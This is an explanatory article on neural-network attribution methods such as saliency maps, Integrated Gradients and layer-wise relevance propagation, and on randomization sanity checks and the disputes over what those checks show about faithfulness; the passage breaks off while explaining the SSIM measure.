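# Do attribution methods show what a neural network uses? Tests of saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation

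## What attribution scores are, and what it means for a network to use a feature

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, and computes an output, such as a label, the next word or a move. An attribution method gives each feature of the input, meaning each pixel, word or chess piece, a score for its part in one such output. Researchers usually display the scores for an image as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

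People want these scores to help them find a network's faults. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who can see which part of the scan led to the prediction can more easily notice where the model goes wrong. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that can go unnoticed when accuracy is high. Both uses require scores that are correct about the network, but defining "correct" is harder than it seems.

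### From input to logit

Wang and colleagues write an ordinary network as a chain of layers:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here x is the list of input numbers x₁ to xₙ. Each W is a grid of weights, and each b is a list of constants called biases. Training determines both. The function φ acts on every number separately. It is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number inside a layer is the activation of one neuron. Convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, fit the same formula.

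The last layer produces one raw score, the logit, for each class or action, and a step called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain a logit. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why with an output that squashes the sum of two inputs into the range from 0 to 1. With a reference value of zero, an input of 100 on its own contributes 0.5 to the squashed output. If the second input is also 100, the contribution of the first falls to 0.25. Before the squashing, the first input contributes 100 in both cases. A drawback of explaining logits is that a neuron that raises every logit equally gets credit for each of them, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average weight across classes from the weight for each class.

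An attribution method has to produce n scores from a single logit. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of scores fit a single prediction unless a further constraint narrows the choice. Each method below adds its own constraint. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort these constraints into five kinds of choice: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which perturbations to try, and which quantity to conserve on the way back through the network. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

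### How the main methods compute their scores

The earliest of the gradient-based scores is the plain gradient:

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient score of feature i is the rate at which the logit changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model, this equals the feature's coefficient. People already inspect coefficients to debug linear models, so inspecting gradients was a natural way to examine networks. The original saliency maps for images use the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's red, green and blue channels, so they lose the sign.

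Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues found that the product of the gradient and the input gives much better-looking maps than the gradient alone. They also justify the product as a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in a ReLU network without biases the products sum exactly to the output, because multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

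Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients for places where the function has gone flat, so that the gradient at the input is zero even though the feature mattered on the way there. Their method needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image or a zero vector for a text. The score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score for feature i is its average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

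Gradient maps of images tend to look like static. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of N copies of the input, each with fresh random noise gₖ added:

(1/N) Σₖ ∂f(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the version that averages signed values. Sarpong and Commey give a version that averages absolute values instead. They show that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the network's function, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any such function.

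Guided Backpropagation also aims at cleaner pictures, by a different route. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the logit and passes a signal back one layer at a time. At a ReLU, the ordinary procedure lets the signal r through if the neuron's input z was positive on the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition:

pass r back if z > 0 and r > 0; otherwise pass back 0

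The result is no longer a gradient. Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot identify negative influence on the output.

Grad-CAM gives up on individual pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid Aₖ records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights every grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to its cells, and adds up the weighted grids:

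max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

The motive was the discovery that such networks can locate objects even when trained only on labels for whole images. The map shows a blurry region when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

Occlusion skips derivatives altogether. It replaces a feature or a patch with a baseline value, runs the network again, and records the difference:

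f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Occlusion is appealing because it measures a change in the output directly. But it is slow, taking up to hours for one image in some versions, and the result depends on how much of the input is covered at once. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) slid grey squares of several sizes over the same image, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

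SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Imagine the features arriving one by one, in some order, and credit each with the change in output at its arrival. The score is the average of that credit over all n! orders:

(1/n!) Σ over orders [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

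The averaging is meant to treat features fairly when they work jointly. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most SHAP programs approximate the scores. Users must also decide how to represent an absent feature. A program can put in a fixed baseline value, draw replacement values from the data, or average over the inputs that share the features still present. These choices give different scores when features are correlated.

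Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as a sum to distribute. It starts with the whole score at the output neuron and shares it out among that neuron's inputs, then among their inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The total R is supposed to stay the same throughout:

Σ R in every layer = f(x)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is appealing because it traces all of a network's output back to parts of the input. LRP has several propagation rules, which differ in how each neuron divides its share of the output among the neurons that feed into it.

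### Four meanings of "use"

The claim that a network uses a feature could mean that the output is sensitive to the feature, so that a small change in the feature would change the output. It could mean that the feature contributes to the output, accounting for part of the difference between that output and the output at some baseline. It could mean that removing the feature will change the output. Or it could mean that the network processes the feature, through some internal mechanism that detects it and does something with it.

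People don't usually distinguish these senses of "use" in everyday speech, but a network can use a feature in one sense without using it in the others. Take f = 3a + b, at the point where a = 0 and b = 2, so the output is 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, which ranks a first. Gradient times input is 0 for a and 2 for b, which ranks b first. Both scores are correct, because nudging a moves the output three times as much as nudging b by the same amount, while the present output of 2 comes entirely from b.

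Sundararajan and colleagues use another function, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), to show what can go wrong with gradients. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though x is the only feature and increasing it from the baseline of 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

| Score (baseline 0 where needed) | a in 3a + b | b in 3a + b | x in 1 − max(0, 1 − x) |
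| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 3 | 1 | about 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Gradient times input measures contribution correctly when the function is linear. It fails when the function is nonlinear, because the method extrapolates from the slope at a single point.

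Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local and contribution scores global, and illustrate the difference with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the local scores, which favour the second investment by nearly ten to one. But if the portfolio holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. They argue that an explanation should usually be global. That seems right for explaining why a network produced an output, but wrong for identifying what would change it.

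Srinivas and Fleuret show that the two notions can disagree within a single function. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) the function has the same slopes, and x₁ has three times the influence of x₂. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point, (4, 4) at the second and (10, 6) at the third. The ranking changes because the path from the baseline crosses the region where x₂ has the steeper slope, and that region makes up a larger share of a shorter path.

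A feature's contribution also depends on its baseline, the value that stands for its absence. In 3a + b, the feature a received a contribution of 0 because its value, 0, was the same as its baseline. If the baseline of a were −1 instead, and the baseline of b stayed at 0, a would receive 3 and b would still receive 2. When the baseline for an image is black, a black pixel can never receive a contribution, even when the network is recognizing a black cat.

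For a single feature in a linear function, removal agrees with contribution. When features interact, removal can give a feature a higher or lower score than contribution does. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature one half. In the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at the same point, either feature can substitute for the other. Removing one doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both features zero, and the gradient is also zero. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature one half.

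Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which is still recognizable when any single pixel is missing but much harder to recognize when a whole wheel is missing. Ancona and colleagues found the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and single-pixel occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking, the occlusion ranking had the larger effect at first, but the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that the pixels in the middle may matter as a group even though each one hardly matters alone.

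Finally, a network can process a feature without the feature affecting its output. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute max(0, a), and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The output doesn't depend on a, so the gradient, contribution and removal effect are all zero, even though both neurons detect a. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses terms from neuroscience to separate a unit's receptive field, its sensitivity to the input, from its projective field, its effect on the output. In the example, both neurons have receptive fields that respond to a, but their projective fields cancel.

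The opposite problem is that a network's output can stay the same while the computation behind it changes. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) treats this as a problem for attribution methods that mask the image. A masked image can restore the original output through a different internal route, in which case the mask explains a computation that the network did not perform on the original image. Some methods cannot detect such differences even in principle. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on every input get identical scores, regardless of their internal structure. That requirement is sensible for questions about inputs and outputs, but it means that their scores cannot distinguish the network with the two cancelling neurons from one that has no connection to *a*.

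### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Earlier papers on explanation had often conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

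Attribution scores can also be useful without showing what a network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

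Faithfulness normally can't be tested by comparing the scores with the true ones, because the true scores for a trained network are unknown. Training data include the right label for each image, but not which pixels a network should rely on or which ones it does rely on. People can't supply this information either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary. Annotators asked to mark the important region give their own view of what should matter. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the common practice of measuring how much of the score falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In their example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, their method also highlights the leaf. The method may be wrong, or the network may really recognize the butterfly partly by what it sits on, in which case the method is right and the box is misleading.

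Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because, in every empirical test they could think of, a bad result could come from the attribution method, from odd behaviour of the model, or from the artificial inputs that the test created. The only clean way to avoid this ambiguity is to build a network whose reliance on a feature is known beforehand, for instance by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking that the network has learned it. Attribution scores for that network can then be checked against a known answer, but the results give only indirect evidence about any other network.

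Everything else rests on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them, so its explanations for those inputs should also be similar. The third, which underlies heatmaps in general, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that any of these assumptions is true, and two of the toy functions above are counterexamples. The network with the cancelling neurons has the same outputs as one that ignores a, which contradicts the first assumption if "reasoning" includes internal computation. The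 product x₁·x₂ contradicts the independence part of the third.

They also criticize how researchers used the tests. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two don't match, and one such input is enough to call the method unfaithful. They propose measuring faithfulness by degrees, for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space, and working out when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

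*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a given tolerance and a given family of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or the network. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce (validity). This definition resolves the disagreement over 3a + b. The gradient predicts the effects of small changes, and gradient times input predicts the effect of setting a feature to zero, so anyone who calls either of them faithful has to name the intervention. Validity is the harder condition for ordinary image classifiers to meet, because few of them were trained on photographs with regions covered by grey squares.

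Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three such measures. Infidelity measures how badly the scores approximate changes in the output. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the top-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features are kept. A report that one attribution method is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

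## Does the map change when the learned weights are destroyed?

The correct attribution scores for a trained network are unknown, but researchers can change the network in a known way and check whether the scores change too. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea. One replaces the network's weights, which hold what it learned in training, with random numbers. This makes the predictions worthless, so a saliency map that stays the same can't have been explaining the original predictions.

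Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't change its maps. Whether an invariance matters depends on what the map is used for. For example, a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't help someone debugging a network find a fault in what it learned. The tests can rule out a method for such a task, but they can't show that its maps are right. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

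### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomization test comes in two forms. In cascading randomization, the experimenter randomizes the layers cumulatively, from the output towards the input. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. At each stage they replaced the weights, biases and normalization constants of one more block of layers and computed the maps again. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The other form randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

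They also ran both forms on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

The data randomization test breaks the link between images and labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the two small datasets and trained new networks on them to over 95% training accuracy. Such a network can only memorize its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

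### When are two maps alike?

In both tests, Adebayo and colleagues judged whether a map had changed by eye and with four numerical measures. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orderings. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. One version uses absolute values, so it measures whether the same pixels get large scores of either sign. The other keeps the signs, so it also reflects whether a pixel that counted for the class now counts against it.

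The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps one small window at a time, so it detects shared local patterns of light and dark. The last measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell (a "histogram of gradients", or HOG), and correlates the results, so it detects shared outlines. To calibrate the measures, they compared maps with random noise and noise with noise, and nearly all the averages were within 0.005 of zero. High values therefore mean that two maps have something in common, although it may only be the input image.

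Different similarity measures can give opposite results on this test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the test for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, with saliency maps built into the model. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which by itself would suggest that the maps failed the test. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the overlap between the top-scoring tenths of the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative scores. Such maps consist mostly of the same even background, so their cosine similarity is high even if their peaks are in different places.

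### Results by method

The plain gradient changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as sensitive, although its SSIM scores for Inception v3 stayed among the highest, alongside those of the methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are blurry and never negative, like the ones in *qZACH-ViT*. Grad-CAM's pass therefore depends on how its maps looked and on the other measures.

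Adebayo and colleagues first reported that Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network they randomized. They reported the same for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. These results were partly due to a bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed an error in the original code that kept both maps unchanged while the early layers were being randomized. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures matched the Guided Backpropagation pictures exactly, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero and the product should have been zero too.

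Adebayo and colleagues later published an erratum with their code, withdrawing the claim that the Guided Backpropagation map is completely invariant to the weights. The map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but it becomes distorted once the lower layers are random. They found that even a fully random network produces a map that looks a lot like the input image. Sixt and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and the Guided Backpropagation map stayed identical when they randomized the last layer. Several versions of LRP also failed the test, because their backward pass loses information about the later layers.

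So the failure is smaller than Adebayo and colleagues first reported, but it is still serious, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts. The erratum also casts doubt on one of their most striking pictures, which shows two virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps of a skeletal X-ray. One map is from a network trained to estimate children's ages, and the other is from a completely random network. Their similarity may come from the same faulty code.

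For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. In the maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values all remained high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Anyone looking only at the pictures would have wrongly thought that the explanation had survived.

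Shuffling the labels produced a similar pattern. The gradient and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

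### The dispute over signs

Researchers had already argued over Integrated Gradients by then. In a shorter workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the result for their method came from taking absolute values and including pixels whose score had to be zero.

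The zeros come from the baseline. When it is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero from every network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. When two maps share that many zeros, their absolute values correlate strongly whatever the other pixels contain. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute values are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is about

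3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% of them are. So a correlation near 1 on MNIST is almost no evidence about the two networks.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they used absolute values and included only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They also noted that a random network's scores add up to almost zero. By completeness, the sum equals the logit minus the logit at the baseline, and that difference shrinks when the weights are destroyed. The change is not visible in a heatmap because plotting software rescales every map to the same range of colours.

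They tested one method on one dataset, and said that they were not showing attribution methods to be trustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues came out later that year and reports the correlations both with and without signs. It responds to the point about rescaling by arguing that a property people can't see in a picture won't affect how they read it.

Both sides are right, because Integrated Gradients passes the test as a list of signed numbers but fails it as a heatmap of absolute values. Many users see only the heatmap. Sundararajan and Taly themselves agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that the visualizations needed more work.

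### How the image gets into the map

The correlation of 0.4 that remained in the reply comes entirely from the image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies the image by an average gradient, and in a random network that gradient is effectively noise. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this by multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors. The absolute values of the two products had an average correlation of 0.424 over the non-black pixels, about where the curve had levelled off.

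A linear model f(x) = w · x shows the same thing exactly. Its gradient is w everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

If w is random, the gradient map is white noise, as it should be, while the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues make this point too, but their formula has a stray factor of one half, which doesn't affect their argument. They put an extra α under the integral, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. The scores would therefore add up to only half of f(x) − f(x′), which breaks completeness.

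Multiplication can't be the whole story, because the outlines of objects also appear in maps from methods that never multiply by the input. To explain these, Adebayo and colleagues analysed about the smallest convolutional network possible. It slides one filter w of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j). Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the neuron at that position is on, meaning that its response is positive, and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, every pixel feeds into nine neurons, each time through a different one of the nine weights. A small change in the pixel gets through only where the neuron is on. Up to the order in which one numbers the weights, the gradient is therefore

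∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

In this formula, the gradient depends only on the weights and on which of the nine neurons are on, not directly on the pixel's own brightness. In an even region of the image, the neurons are all on or all off, so the gradient is either the sum of the weights or zero, and it is the same for every pixel there. At an edge, some neurons can be on while others are off, which gives the gradient a different value.

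For example, take a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and a filter that gives a weight of 2 to the left neighbour, −3 to the pixel itself and 0.5 to the right neighbour. Its response is −0.5 in the dark half and −2.5 in the bright half, so the neurons there are off. Only the neuron centred on the last dark pixel is on, with a response of 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5. The gradient is 2, −3 and 0.5 for the three pixels around the boundary and zero for all the others. The map marks the edge even though the filter's weights are arbitrary and untrained.

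This doesn't happen with every filter. If all the weights are positive and every pixel is brighter than zero, no neuron switches off and the gradient is the same everywhere away from the border. The derivation also covers only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues say a similar principle may hold for stacked layers, and one reviewer called the analysis hand-wavy. But there is independent evidence that untrained convolutional layers preserve a lot of the image. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment in which a simple classifier made only 2% errors on MNIST using features from a random convolutional network.

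### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, with no training data and no model to explain. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches by SSIM, and their maps also changed least under randomization. The edges in a picture of a bird lie mostly in the areas people expect a bird classifier to use, so a viewer can easily take a map that highlights them as confirmation of that expectation.

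The comparison shows that a convincing map can be made without a model, but not that a map with edges in it is wrong. Networks process edges too, as one reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper objected. Another noted that a one-layer convolutional network is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges may be a correct explanation of it.

Randomizing a network's weights can help show whether a particular method's maps depend on what the network learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose masks can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the masks from a trained network and from a fully random one had an average correlation of 0.278. At a threshold of 0.5, the area selected by both masks was about 4% of the area selected by at least one. The masks therefore depend heavily on the learned weights, even though they can resemble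 edge maps.

### Text classifiers and object detectors

The parameter randomization test is now standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. However, most of the original results were about image classifiers and only partly carry over to other networks.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. On Inception, the maps made without it looked random from the third stage of randomization onwards, and their SSIM was about half that of the usual version. This supports the explanation that multiplying by the input carries the picture into the map. They then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews.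 Both versions changed, and the median similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

They give two reasons for the difference. First, BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a long list of numbers that lacks the visible structure of a photograph. Second, they get one score per token by adding up the scores of all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative scores cancel.

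Some of the contrast between images and text also comes from the measures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The Spearman correlation for images also fell to about zero after the first randomization, with or without the multiplier, so by that measure images and text behave alike. However, image maps, unlike text maps, can still contain a recognizable picture that misleads the reader.

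Object detectors make several kinds of prediction at once, since they both name the objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They scored the changes by eye on 15 detections, with 7 as the highest possible score:

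| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. Guided Backpropagation gets the best score in the table on EfficientDet-D0, but it differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and this detector has none. The two methods are therefore identical here, and the pass is not evidence that Guided Backpropagation would pass on a network with ReLUs. On Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept the SSIM high even as the pattern moved across the image.

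Padmanabhan and colleagues give inconsistent overall verdicts. At one point they count every combination as a pass because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed to some degree, but in their conclusions only EfficientDet-D0 passes. The verdicts differ because there is no agreed threshold for how much a map has to change.

For the label test, they trained another version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris, using random class labels and adding noise to the positions of the boxes. All the methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation. For some detections, though, the maps differed from those of the properly trained detector only in intensity and texture.

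## What passing or failing a randomization test proves

A randomization test yields a number, the similarity between a map of the trained network and a map of a damaged copy. Anyone who judges an attribution method by that number relies on up to four premises:

1. Random weights change what the network computes.
2. When the computation changes, a faithful map changes too.
3. A similarity score such as SSIM measures how much the map has changed.
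4. The more the map changes, the better the method is.

Researchers have used the randomization test both to reject methods whose maps stay the same and to rank methods by their scores. Only ranking them requires the claim that more change is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization and occlusion tests rank attribution methods differently. When they randomized three ImageNet classifiers from the output downwards, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and the LRP variants clearly beat the three gradient methods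 on this test, so the two tests can't be ranking the methods by the same quality.

Several of the authors, including Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had also co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had an interest in defending it. That is a reason for some caution about the occlusion results, which they acknowledge depend on what replaces the patches. But their main arguments are mathematical, so anyone can check them.

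### How much should a faithful map change?

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A faithful map therefore gives the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

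They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the first 12 layers and randomizing the rest. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible. The maps aren't evidence that LRP is faithful, because LRP produced them. The argument about g and φ doesn't depend on LRP, but strictly it covers only pixels that have no effect on the lower layers' output, and there are probably few of those in a real network.

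Some networks also keep much of their output when a layer becomes random. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input, which travels along a "skip connection". Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. When the random layer was a convolution near the output, the part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed. The part that came through the random weights changed a lot, but it was too weak to alter the whole map much. Since the network's output mostly survived, a map that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

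This argument works best for the version of the test that randomizes one layer at a time. The cascading version randomizes the final layer first, so it doesn't preserve the original logits.

Binder and colleagues' most general argument concerns strongly active channels, and it applies to any ReLU network. Take a neuron with two groups of inputs, and suppose that every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as every activation in the weak group. Draw the neuron's weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. How likely is it that the weak group contributes more to the neuron than the strong group? Their theorem gives the tail of a Cauchy distribution:

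P = ½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak inputs / number of strong inputs)

If the groups are the same size and K is 10, then γ is 1 and P is about 3.2%. The theorem presents this as the probability that the strong group's sum is positive and the weak group's sum is at least as large. But the proof in the supplement takes it as given that the strong group's sum is positive, which happens only half the time. So 3.2% is a conditional probability, and the event in the theorem has a probability of about 1.6%. The correction helps their case, since they want to show that the event is rare. (Both figures are upper bounds, because the strong activations may be more than ten times as large.)

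The conditional probability also depends on the sizes of the groups. With 100 weak inputs for every strong one, γ is 10 and the probability rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated K and γ from the activations of their three classifiers, and the resulting probabilities were low.

So regions that strongly activate the last intact layer will probably still have the largest scores in absolute value after randomization. But the signs of the scores in a faithful map should still change, because random weights centred on zero are as likely to make a strong input count against the output as for it. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it uses absolute values.

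These arguments show that a faithful map can keep some of its structure after randomization, but they don't explain how a faithful map could stay identical when the last layer is randomized, as the Guided Backpropagation map did when Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16.

### Why noisy maps score well

SSIM multiplies two fractions for each small window of the two maps A and B. One of them is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

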